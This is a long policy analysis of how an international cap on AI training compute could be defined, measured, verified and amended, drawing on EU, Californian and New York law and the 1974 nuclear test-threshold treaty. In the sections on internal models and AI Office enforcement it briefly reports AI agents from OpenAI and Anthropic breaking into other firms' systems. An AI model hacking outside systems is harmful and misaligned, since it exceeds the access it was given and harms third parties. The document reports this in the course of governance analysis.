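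MIRI's claim that sixteen H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP also depends on the number format. The notes by Scher and colleagues show that they assumed FP8 at 50% utilisation, which they call "realistic but optimistic". FP16 at full utilisation, which nobody achieves, would give about the same result, since sixteen chips at 989 trillion operations per second each perform 9.98 × 10^23 operations in 730 days. FP8 doubles that speed, which cancels the halved utilisation. At 50% utilisation, FP16 would take four years. The theoretical minimum, FP8 at full utilisation, is one year.

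### What a 30% error does to a ban

Whatever method a provider chooses, the European Commission asks for a result that the provider judges, as best it can, to be accurate within 30% of the reported estimate. The provider must also document its assumptions and the uncertainty. A reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore stand for anything between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25, and the top of that range is over the European threshold. Notifications give two significant digits, but the tolerance is too wide to support that precision, since a reported 2.3 × 10^25 could be 1.6 × 10^25 or 3.0 × 10^25.

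Imprecise measurement does little harm in a disclosure law. *Training Compute Thresholds* argued that the details of measurement were not critical when the compute used for the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. A developer just under the threshold this year will probably be far over it with its next model. Under a cap, however, that growth has to stop at the limit, so developers who want the best model they can lawfully train will all end up close to it.

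With a cap of 10^24 FLOP and a 30% tolerance, a developer can be sure of complying only if its estimate is below 10^24 ÷ 1.3, or about 7.7 × 10^23. An inspector whose estimates have the same error can be sure of a violation only above 10^24 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4 × 10^24. Between those figures, neither can tell from an estimate whether anyone broke the treaty.

Models in that band would hardly be more dangerous than lawful ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that small differences in compute tend to produce small differences in performance. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate MIRI cites, 30% more compute equals less than three months of algorithmic progress. The greater danger is that one government accuses another of cheating and neither can prove its case.

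### What an inspector can see

Inspectors at a declared data centre can establish three of the four quantities in the hardware formula without trusting the developer. They can count the chips, log the hours and calculate peak performance from the chip's design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* judges that neither counting chip-hours nor estimating theoretical performance needs significant research. A power meter gives a rough idea of the fourth quantity, how heavily the chips are used, but it cannot distinguish new calculations from repeated ones.

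Utilisation and architecture are harder to check, because the developer knows both but an inspector has to take its word or look inside the system. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists several ways to count operations directly, including performance counters on the chips, scans of the code they execute and estimates from power use. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would see the training code and data before a large run and could work out P, D and the number format from them. They would still have to check that the chips ran that code.

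A false description of the work can cause a much larger error than a wrong utilisation figure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of a developer that claims to use 20% of a data centre for training and 80% for inference, but uses all of it for a single training run. The true training compute is then five times the declared amount.

Inspectors can look for such discrepancies by accounting for the whole site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes adding up all the declared and verified uses, subtracting the total from the chips' capacity and checking whether enough remains for an illegal run. In a year, 1,000 H100s could perform 3.1 × 10^25 operations in FP16. A hidden run of 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation would take up 8% of that capacity, which careful accounting should reveal. With 100,000 chips, the same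 run would take up only 0.08%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a small share of all compute could fall within the margin of error, especially if inspectors rely on sensors outside the chips. The accounts therefore have to be most precise at the largest sites, which are also the easiest to find.

No counting method helps with undeclared sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% utilisation in FP16, 10,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in three days. Other sources can narrow the gap. The paper also notes that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the facilities it has identified house only 15% of the total.

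### The 150-kiloton precedent

Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974, which limited test yields to 150 kilotons. This limit spared the United States and the Soviet Union disputes over wording, but they spent much of the next sixteen years arguing about measurements. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from the period, calls detecting and identifying tests of this size easy, but estimating their yield "remarkably contentious".

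American seismologists overestimated the size of Soviet nuclear tests because they converted shock waves to kilotons with a formula based mainly on tests in Nevada, according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of the energy, while the rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. The Americans had reason to expect this error. In 1965 they had exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, where the rock also transmits well, and the Nevada formula put it at 300 kilotons.

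The estimates also had random error. Officials described the method as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. In 1977 a panel of scientists agreed that the estimates needed a correction for geology, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

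In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987), Evernden and Marsh argued that claims of Soviet tests above the 150-kiloton limit were incorrect because they failed to allow for geology. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* sets out the sceptics' argument that a limit measured to a factor of two was basically unverifiable. With the best correction for geology, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but no more than chance would produce, and the same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. Van der Vink and Paine favoured a complete test ban themselves, so their accusation that its opponents exaggerated the uncertainty to delay it deserves some caution.

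The governments had foreseen that weapon designers might overshoot by accident. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a summary from the Federation of American Scientists, reproduces their understanding that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not be violations, although either side could ask for consultations. They never agreed how large a slight breach could be. In 1976 Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, confirmed in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* that the United States would design tests for yields of up to 150 kilotons, leaving no margin. He also wanted the American ambassador to avoid committing to any permissible size of breach.

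In the 1980s the Reagan administration demanded a method called CORRTEX. The shock wave from the explosion crushes a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb, and the yield is calculated from the speed of the crushing. Supporters claimed that the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, similar to the European tolerance for training compute. In 1988 Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch it used on an American test. According to van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX gave a yield between 155 and 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation of the treaty, while the Soviet seismic instruments that the Americans had dismissed gave 140 kilotons. The State Department declared that the test conformed to the treaty.

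The two governments agreed on a new verification protocol in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. FAS reports that the protocol combined seismic monitoring with measurement close to the explosion for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and provided for on-site inspection of tests planned above 35 kilotons. Intrusive checks therefore began well below the treaty's limit, and they relied on the governments declaring the yields they planned.

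The most useful part of this history for a compute cap is the difference between random and systematic error. A country that tested at 300 kilotons had only one chance in forty of appearing to comply, so it could not rely on random error to hide a violation. Systematic error is more dangerous because it recurs and somebody may know about it. If inspectors assume 40% utilisation at a site that secretly achieves 55%, its owner can perform almost 38% more operations in every run than they estimate. If they assume 50% at a site that achieves 40%, they will overstate every run by a quarter and may accuse an innocent developer. The remedy is calibration, which the test ban treaty provided for through an exchange of data on explosions of known yield. However, the treaty required the exchange only upon ratification, and it took place in 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect.

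A compute cap is easier to obey than a 150-kiloton limit on nuclear explosions, because a developer can stop a training run after any step, while an explosion can't be stopped partway. An accidental overshoot is therefore much harder to excuse, so most of the allowance in a treaty should cover inspectors' errors.

### A margin, a method or a ceiling

The simplest remedy is a safety margin. Developers could plan for no more than 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, though honest ones would lose almost a quarter of their allowance. Or inspectors could report a violation only when their estimate exceeded the cap by a fixed percentage, but that would tempt developers to treat the margin as part of the allowance. The American decision to test right up to 150 kilotons suggests that many would use all of it. A margin also doesn't reduce the error, and 30% on either side leaves a wide range of estimates open to dispute.

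A prescribed method would shrink that band, because two people counting the same training code in the same way should get almost the same number. Casper and colleagues want accounting rules to work consistently across companies and countries, which a free choice of method prevents. It would be safer to prescribe counting the operations in the training code, with fixed rules for recomputation and number formats, than to prescribe 6 × P × D. That formula undercounts models that pass each token through the same layers several times, so developers would have a reason to build them. Counting from the code gives inspectors an exact number, provided they can confirm which code the chips ran.

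A treaty could avoid that condition by counting developers' chip-time at full capacity, which means setting U to 100%. Inspectors would need only the number of chips, the hours and the peak performance. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that a customer's total use of compute is an upper bound for any single workload, even when the cloud provider does not know what the customer is running. However, counting at full capacity would give a much higher total than the number of operations actually performed.

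| Measure of the example run | FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6 × P × D | 5.1 × 10^23 |
| Hardware formula at 40% utilisation | 6.8 × 10^23 |
| Full capacity in FP16 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Full capacity in FP8 | 3.4 × 10^24 |

If the MIRI cap applied to full capacity, it would forbid this run even in FP16. The parties could raise the cap to 2.5 × 10^24 to allow for a typical utilisation of 40%, but a developer that achieved 60% could then perform 1.5 × 10^24 real operations. The treaty would also have to base the peak on the fastest format the chip supports, because MIRI rates the H100 in FP16 and a developer using FP8 could exceed that rating.

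These remedies work better in stages, much as the 1990 protocol reserved its closest measurements for larger tests. Inspectors would first calculate the most operations the hardware could have performed during the run. A run on 1,000 H100s that lasts less than about 5.8 days cannot exceed 10^24 FLOP in FP8 even at full utilisation, so they would not need to ask about its efficiency or architecture. For longer runs, they would count the operations in the code by the prescribed method and compare the result with chip counters and power readings. A margin of perhaps 5% would cover the remaining disagreement, and an excess within that margin would lead to consultations. Before the cap takes effect, inspectors should run a workload of known size at each large site to measure their instruments' error.

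## Who is bound, and which activities fall outside?

A training run can exceed every compute threshold, however compute is counted, and still not be covered, because each domestic definition applies its threshold only to certain models and developers. These conditions can exclude more training than any choice about how to count utilisation or synthetic data. They make sense in laws about products and large companies, but under an international cap, several of them would exempt the training that other governments have most reason to fear.

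### The European market condition

The EU AI Act's threshold covers only general-purpose models that have been placed on the EU market. Before then, the Act's definition excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities".

The European Commission takes a broad view of what counts as placing a model on the market. The supplier must act in the course of a commercial activity, but it can be from any country and doesn't have to charge for the model. Downloads, cloud services, physical copies and website chatbots all count. If one company has another build a model for it and then markets that model, the first company is the provider. A foreign developer can stay outside the Act by excluding use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If another firm builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, that firm becomes the provider.

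The market condition comes from product-safety law. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the safety group Apollo Research, interprets the Act using the Commission's general guide to product rules, because the Act grew out of that body of law. Product-safety law usually applies once a manufacturer supplies a product. A faulty toaster can hurt few people while it is still in the workshop, and inspecting every prototype would be expensive and protect hardly anyone.

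The Act does cover some development. A provider that plans to market a model in the EU may have to notify the Commission before training it, and Stan reports that the Commission can now evaluate models before release. But a developer with no plans to market a model presumably doesn't have to notify the Commission.

A cap could not include the exclusion for research and development, because every model is in development while its developer trains it, so the exclusion would exempt all training.

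### Models that stay inside a company

The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include using it only internally, if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A bank that used its own general-purpose model to decide on loans would therefore be a provider, even if no customer had access to it. A company whose model only summarised the minutes of staff meetings probably would not be a provider.

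This boundary became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in, and warns companies not to assume that unreleased models are outside the Act. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, is more reassuring, advising that the Act generally does not apply to internal use, apart from the two cases the Commission names.

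Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU AI Act covers models that companies use only internally. The Act applies to AI systems when a provider markets them or puts them into service, and putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models the Act mentions only marketing, which suggests that lawmakers left internal models out. But companies usually connect a model to tools, files and permissions, which makes it part of a system. Under recital 97, a model counts as marketed once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. On this reading, an American laboratory that lets engineers in Dublin use its internal coding agent has placed the underlying model on the EU market.

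The same recital weakens this argument because it exempts purely internal processes, with the two exceptions the Commission repeats. The Act also exempts models and systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research. A laboratory might claim that exemption for a model used only to help design its successor, the internal use that Pistillo singles out as potentially concerning.

### From compute spending to revenue

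California's and New York's laws apply to a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a foundation model above 10^26 operations, whether or not the model is sold. Releasing the model triggers a public report, but large developers also have duties while it is unreleased. In New York, they must submit summaries of risks from internal use every three months, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The two states therefore cover the unreleased models whose status is disputed in Europe.

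Both states reserve the heavier duties for developers above a financial threshold, and New York has changed what its threshold measures. In the original bill, as the New York State Senate published it, a "large developer" had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on compute for training such models. Cooley adds that the developer must also have spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model. The March 2026 amendments replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test, which includes affiliates' revenue and covers the previous calendar year.

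A spending test depends on the price of chips. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour and achieves 40% of its 16-bit peak. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs $140 million. If the rent fell to $1.40, the same run would cost $98 million. The model would then no longer have counted as a frontier model under the original New York law, though its capabilities would be the same. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar condition. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers would have used the average market price of cloud compute at the start of training. This would have prevented a company with cheap chips of its own from reporting a lower cost, but the condition would still have exempted more models as prices fell.

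Revenue is easier to establish, since a company knows last year's figure before it starts a run. But it measures a company's ability to pay for compliance, which has little to do with how dangerous its model is. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the two tests could cover different companies. A start-up that had spent $150 million on compute and had no revenue would have counted as large under New York's first test but does not under the second.

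The case for a revenue test is proportionality, the principle that a legal burden should suit the risk and the resources of whoever bears it. In SB 53's opening findings, California lists "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" as an aim, but concedes that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be needed. The civil penalties in both states' laws apply only to large developers, so a small developer that never published its report would face no fine under them.

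### Five developers above every threshold

Suppose five developers each train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how the domestic laws would treat them.

| Developer | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government's military laboratory | Outside, if it never markets the model | Probably outside | Outside, because the law covers only nongovernmental bodies |
| A rich company that never sells or releases its model | Disputed, unless the model is essential to a service or affects people's rights | Covered, including internal use | Covered, if any of the work is in New York |
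| A start-up with no revenue that releases its model | Covered, because revenue does not matter | Covered, with light duties and no fines | Covered in the same way, if the model has a link to New York |
| A consortium whose five members, in five countries, contribute equally | Covered once the model is on the market; the coordinator is usually the provider | Unclear, because no member reaches 10^26 alone | Probably covered as a "group of persons acting in concert", if the model has a link to New York |
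| An institute with a model that only predicts protein structures | Outside | Outside | Outside |

The MIRI draft agreement would ban all five runs unless its technical body granted an exception. The case for an exception is good only for the protein model, which a treaty can exempt through a list of safe, narrow models.

If a cap applied only to models on the market, a developer could train a model above the cap and still comply by keeping it internal, where outsiders could not examine it. Pistillo describes a common intuition among researchers that companies' internal models are often their most capable. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. The Hugging Face incident also shows that a model can harm outsiders before anyone buys it.

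A revenue condition would exempt a start-up that has no sales, even if it has plenty of money. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion from an investor pays for about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 700 times the cap in the MIRI draft. New York's old spending test would do little better, because its $100 million threshold pays for about 70 times the cap.

Some of the domestic wording is worth keeping for cases like the consortium. New York defines a person to include joint ventures and groups acting in concert, so the state can add up the members' work even if no single company did enough to meet the threshold alone. California and New York also define affiliates to include companies under common control, which would stop a developer from dividing a run among its subsidiaries to stay under a cap.

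### Binding the developer before the run

The phrase "initiated the training of" brings the state definitions closest to what a cap needs. It makes a company a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run for which it "intends to use" enough compute. A cap has to apply by the time a run starts, because a developer caught after the run already has the weights.

Although coverage starts early, the state laws require little of developers at that stage. California does not require a developer to notify anyone before training. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that SB 1047 would have required safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a means of full shutdown before initial training, and that SB 53 passed without these requirements. When California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law covers them, and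 whether outsiders can verify that coverage. A treaty should meet both standards.

The state wording would need two changes. Both laws define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which, read strictly, covers only finished models. A cap should prohibit the act of training, so that developers can't argue that an unfinished model is exempt. It should also depend less on intent. If inspectors stopped a run at 8 × 10^23 FLOP, the developer could claim it had meant to stop at 9 × 10^23, below the cap.

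Declarations would largely remove that excuse. Under the MIRI draft, a declaration must estimate the run's total compute, which inspectors can compare with what the run actually uses. An undeclared run would break the agreement once it passed 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth of the cap, whatever its developer intended to do next.

When a company trains a model in a rented data centre, another company owns the chips. The state laws bind only the company that trains the model. A cap should also bind the owner of the chips, because the owner can switch the machines off. At a minimum, it should forbid the owner to host a large run without first seeing an approval.

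### What states would promise

Treaties bind governments, which then have to bind everyone else through their own law. Scher and colleagues therefore wrote a training ban in which each state promises not to conduct a training run above the limits, and not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to do so. The second promise covers companies, universities, charities and individuals. Both promises apply regardless of whether the developer sells the model, how much it earns or why it is training the model.

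This arrangement has good precedent. After the United States ratified the treaty banning chemical weapons, Congress passed an implementing act in 1998 and the Commerce Department issued regulations for American companies. Congress also amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A law implementing a cap could borrow the states' phrase "initiated the training of" and add criminal penalties, which would be awkward to specify in a treaty for every legal system.

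The MIRI draft does not do enough to cover training across borders. If five laboratories in five countries each contribute 3 × 10^23 FLOP to one run, the total is 1.5 × 10^24, but each government could say that nobody on its territory conducted a run above the cap. The treaty should forbid taking part in any run above the cap, wherever the other participants are. It could also copy the chemical weapons treaty's rule that each member must apply its criminal law to its own citizens abroad. Otherwise a company could send its staff to train a model in a country that had not joined. The MIRI draft would make this harder by denying AI chips to such countries, but some of them already have chips.

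A private company may also conduct a secret training run without its government noticing. The draft requires a state that discovers such a run to report and halt it. But under Article I each state also "prohibits and prevents" forbidden development, so a state that reported a hidden run might be admitting that it had violated the article itself. The drafters should specify that a government has met its Article I obligation if it made reasonable efforts to prevent such runs and reported promptly. Otherwise, it would have a reason to conceal the company's run.

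### Government and classified training

Domestic laws mostly do not bind governments. The AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. In the New York State Senate's text, the amended RAISE Act ends its definition of a person with "any other nongovernmental organization". California's SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. These exclusions reflect limits on legislators' authority, so accepting them does not require believing that military training is safe. An American state cannot regulate the Pentagon, and EU members retain authority over their national security.

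A treaty between rival powers cannot make the same exception, because each side worries most about the other's military. A government could also easily exploit the exception to exceed the cap by moving its best private laboratory into the defence ministry.

The strongest objection to including military laboratories is that the MIRI draft's joint American and Chinese inspections could expose secrets. To limit this risk, Scher and colleagues would let inspectors review data on site under supervision, have the facility log their access, and bar them from removing data or storage devices. The draft lists classified data among the material these rules should protect. Even so, it is hard to imagine the Pentagon showing intelligence files to a Chinese official, and a state that refuses access may lose permission for the training run.

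Governments would probably keep classified training below 10^22 FLOP, where the draft requires no approval. They could still fine-tune a model of 100 billion weights on 10 billion tokens of secret documents, the equivalent of tens of thousands of books, which takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. They could also use existing models to read secret documents without any training. But they would lose the ability to train a large new model in secret, which the cap is meant to prevent.

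### Models trained before the agreement

The state laws cover anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, even if they did so before the laws took effect. That is fair for a reporting duty, since a company can still describe an old model. But a ban cannot undo past training, and the MIRI draft lets people keep using models trained before the agreement, subject to its separate limit on further training.

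Some arms treaties went further, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Warships are hard to hide or copy, but anyone can keep a copy of a model's published weights on a few disks. Scher and colleagues conclude that banning the use of models with published weights is not feasible. Deleting unpublished weights would be more practical because few organisations have them, but inspectors could not be sure that a company had destroyed every copy.

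Exempting existing models favours the countries that already have them. The United States and China would keep models trained far above the cap, while a country that had trained none could never catch up. That country might well refuse to join unless it received access to some of those models. The exemption also gives developers a reason to finish their largest runs before the agreement starts. The parties could reduce that incentive by exempting only models trained before they announce negotiations, and treating any later training above the cap as a violation once the treaty is in force.

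### An exemption for small developers

Small developers have a better claim to an exemption from monitoring than from the cap. Inspecting every student project would cost more than it was worth, intrude on people who pose no danger and turn researchers against the treaty. The MIRI draft therefore exempts small runs, whatever the size of the company. Scher and colleagues expect hobbyists not to cross 10^22 FLOP by accident, because reaching it takes a week even on sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

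New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research, along with Empire AI, a public-private research partnership. Under a cap, a company could exploit such an exemption by paying a university to train its model. An academic run of 10^25 FLOP would also be as dangerous as a commercial one.

Universities would still find approval burdensome. One with 64 H100s could reach 5 × 10^22 FLOP in about nine days, and under the MIRI draft, inspectors from two governments would have to visit before training could start. The treaty could keep the same cap for everyone but let university laboratories submit their code and data remotely, or get approval for a series of similar runs at once.

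Who pays could then depend on revenue. New York charges its large developers a share of the cost of administering the law. The MIRI draft instead funds its central budget from the governments on its Executive Council. But each government could recover the money from its own large AI companies, so a university or a start-up with no sales would pay nothing for its inspections.

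## Who may change the definition after it is agreed?

Training methods and chip prices will keep changing after governments agree on a definition, so parts of it will go out of date. The most obvious part is the threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, but the list of what counts towards it can also become outdated. If terms such as "training run" turn out to be unclear, somebody will need the authority to say what they mean.

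Changing the list of what counts toward the total can matter as much as changing the threshold. The laboratory in the earlier example had a European total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP without its parent model's training, and would have had 4.1 × 10^25 with it. For that laboratory, adding parent models to the list would have almost the same effect as dividing the threshold by four.

### Who decides in the European Union

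In the EU, the European Commission can change the compute threshold by a delegated act, a binding rule adopted under power granted by the legislature. Under Article 51(3), in the AI Act Service Desk's edition, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Under Article 97, the Commission first consults experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. The change takes effect if neither objects.

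The list is even easier to change, because most of it is in the annex to the Commission's non-binding guidelines. The Commission dropped parent models from the list between the 2025 draft and final versions, without a vote in Parliament. *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, a note by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, points out that the Commission may also change its whole approach to training compute as technology and the market evolve. The Court of Justice has the final say on unclear wording, but it can rule only when a case reaches it, which can take years.

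In the EU, outside experts can tell the Commission that the 10^25 FLOP threshold is out of date, but they cannot change it. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes a body of 60 independent specialists who alert the AI Office to systemic risks and advise it on how to classify and evaluate models.

### Three years at 10^25

EU lawmakers settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that, by July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states that September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

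In October 2025, the Commission's research centre published a study of training compute in which Erben, Negele and colleagues proposed regular reviews of the threshold, with regulators and expert groups assessing it in between (*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). The following February, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and set aside work on the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update.

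The European Parliament and the Council then amended the AI Act themselves. Their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, changed the duty to promote AI literacy and banned systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, among other changes, but it did not change Article 51. The AI Act Service Desk marks every passage the omnibus added or amended, and its 27 July version has no mark on Article 51 and still gives the threshold as 10^25. The EU therefore passed a full amending law while the supposedly quicker route stayed unused.

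The wording of Article 51(3) may be part of the reason. It gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of developments that could justify a change, but these can justify opposite changes. Better algorithms make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But if the Commission wants to regulate only the leaders, more efficient chips are a reason to raise it, because they let more companies reach 10^25. The instruction to reflect the state of the art does not settle which matters more. A treaty body with an equally vague instruction would probably be unable to decide for the same reason, and its members would have more at stake.

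### What the AI Office has asked since August

Formal disputes under the Commission's new enforcement powers might have clarified how to count training compute, but those reported so far concern other matters. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen describes the first requests for information without mentioning compute. They covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, and how developers monitor use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

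Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports that the AI Office asked those with systemic-risk models extra questions about their safety duties. The Office was therefore already using the classification to decide whom to ask, and presumably relied on the compute figures in providers' notifications.

Attention then shifted to security incidents. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms, while lawyers disputed how far the Act reached. In November, according to Uuk's summary, the Commission went on to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result.

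Providers and officials may well have discussed compute in private. The European Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. This approach suits a small office, and the unit with the new powers had 36 people when those powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). But if an official and a provider agree in a meeting that some kind of computation doesn't count, other providers may never hear of it. Under a treaty, China would not accept an unpublished agreement between an American laboratory and an American official about what the cap covers.

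### California's annual recommendations

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis of the bill, lists the removal of this power among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. The law instead requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can act on it.

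Changing the definition this way is slow even if everybody agrees. If the first report recommended a new threshold and California's legislature passed it in 2027 as an ordinary statute, the change would take effect on 1 January 2028. Lawmakers can make an urgent statute effective immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. New York's regulator can make its own rules, so the two states' nearly identical definitions could come to differ.

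California's choice is defensible for a disclosure law. Which companies a law covers is a political question, and elected legislators can reasonably want to decide it themselves. The existing duties continue while they deliberate, and the worst likely result is that some companies file unnecessary reports.

### Delay loosens a cap

A disclosure trigger is meant to identify the most advanced models. Suppose a legislature sets one at half the compute of the largest training run, and the compute of the largest runs then grows fourfold a year, as it did around 2024. After three years, the trigger is less than 1% of the largest run's compute. It then covers many developers well behind the frontier, and they and their governments ask for a higher trigger. A fixed trigger can also miss a capable model trained efficiently with less compute, though the European Commission can designate such a model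 individually.

A cap is meant to keep everybody below some level of capability, so a fixed number becomes too permissive as training becomes more efficient. The table assumes that efficiency triples each year, a figure MIRI takes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study. The second column gives the compute a developer would have needed at the start to match a model trained later with 10^24 FLOP. The last column shows how far the cap would have to fall to hold capability steady.

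| Years after the start | Equivalent compute at the start | Cap needed to hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 |

At this rate, a cap left unchanged for five years would allow models as capable as those that needed more than twice the compute of the American disclosure threshold when the treaty began.

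The rate is a rough historical estimate. Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Across that range, the compute needed would fall tenfold in 17 to 46 months, which would loosen a fixed cap by the same factor. Since MIRI thinks progress has sped up, the short end of the range is safer to plan for, but the cap would loosen more slowly if the draft agreement's restrictions on research worked.

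A company just over an outdated disclosure trigger wants officials to update it, but a company subject to an outdated cap benefits from delay, because each year it can train a better model with the same allowance. Any procedure that makes change difficult therefore favours whoever wants a looser cap. The FRONTIER Act's threshold can only be raised, which would be the wrong rule for a cap that may need to be lowered as training becomes more efficient.

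### Thirty days and a veto

Scher and colleagues expect the thresholds in their MIRI draft agreement to change after it takes effect, and they deliberately limit how many parties must consent to a change. The Coalition Technical Body proposes changes, and its Director-General can put one into effect immediately for thirty days. Any member of the Executive Council can veto a change, so the United States and China could each block one that the other wanted.

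Suppose a Chinese laboratory discovers a method that cuts the compute needed for training by a factor of ten. The Director-General lowers the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP for thirty days, and the United States wants to make the lower cap permanent. China has the most reason to use its veto because it has the most to gain from the new method.

The veto is less dangerous than it looks because the draft also lets American inspectors refuse individual runs, so they could refuse any that relied on the new method. But if they refused every large Chinese run, China would probably refuse American ones in return. Refusals can deal with a few risky projects, but they would be a poor substitute for updating the cap.

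The emergency power should be limited to lowering the cap. A temporary reduction delays developers, but they can resume if the council rejects it. Developers would keep whatever they trained during a temporary increase, so restoring the cap would not reverse its effects. In thirty days, 1,000 H100s running at 10^15 operations per second each could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. The treaty should also cover runs already under way when the cap falls. The simplest rule would be to pause any run that could exceed the new limit and seal its checkpoints until the council decides.

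### How older treaties change their limits

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals has the best-known procedure for quick changes. Expert panels assess the science at least every four years. The parties may then "adjust" the limits on chemicals already covered, but they must receive the proposal at least six months before they meet. If they try and fail to reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide, as long as this includes majorities of both the developing countries and the rest. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice.

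Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties used both an adjustment and an amendment at a meeting in London in June 1990. The adjustment replaced a planned 50% cut in the main chlorofluorocarbons with a complete phase-out by 2000, and took effect in about eight months. The amendment, which added other chemicals, took just over two years to enter into force.

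A compute treaty could borrow the idea of adjustment but would need to make it faster. With six months' notice before a meeting and about six months after it, a reduction takes at least a year. By then, a threefold gain in efficiency would already have offset a threefold cut. Unlike the Protocol, the treaty should use the same procedure to change the limit and the list, since either can change what the cap allows. If changes to the list needed ratification, a country could decline to ratify a rule that counted a new training method and then use that method freely.

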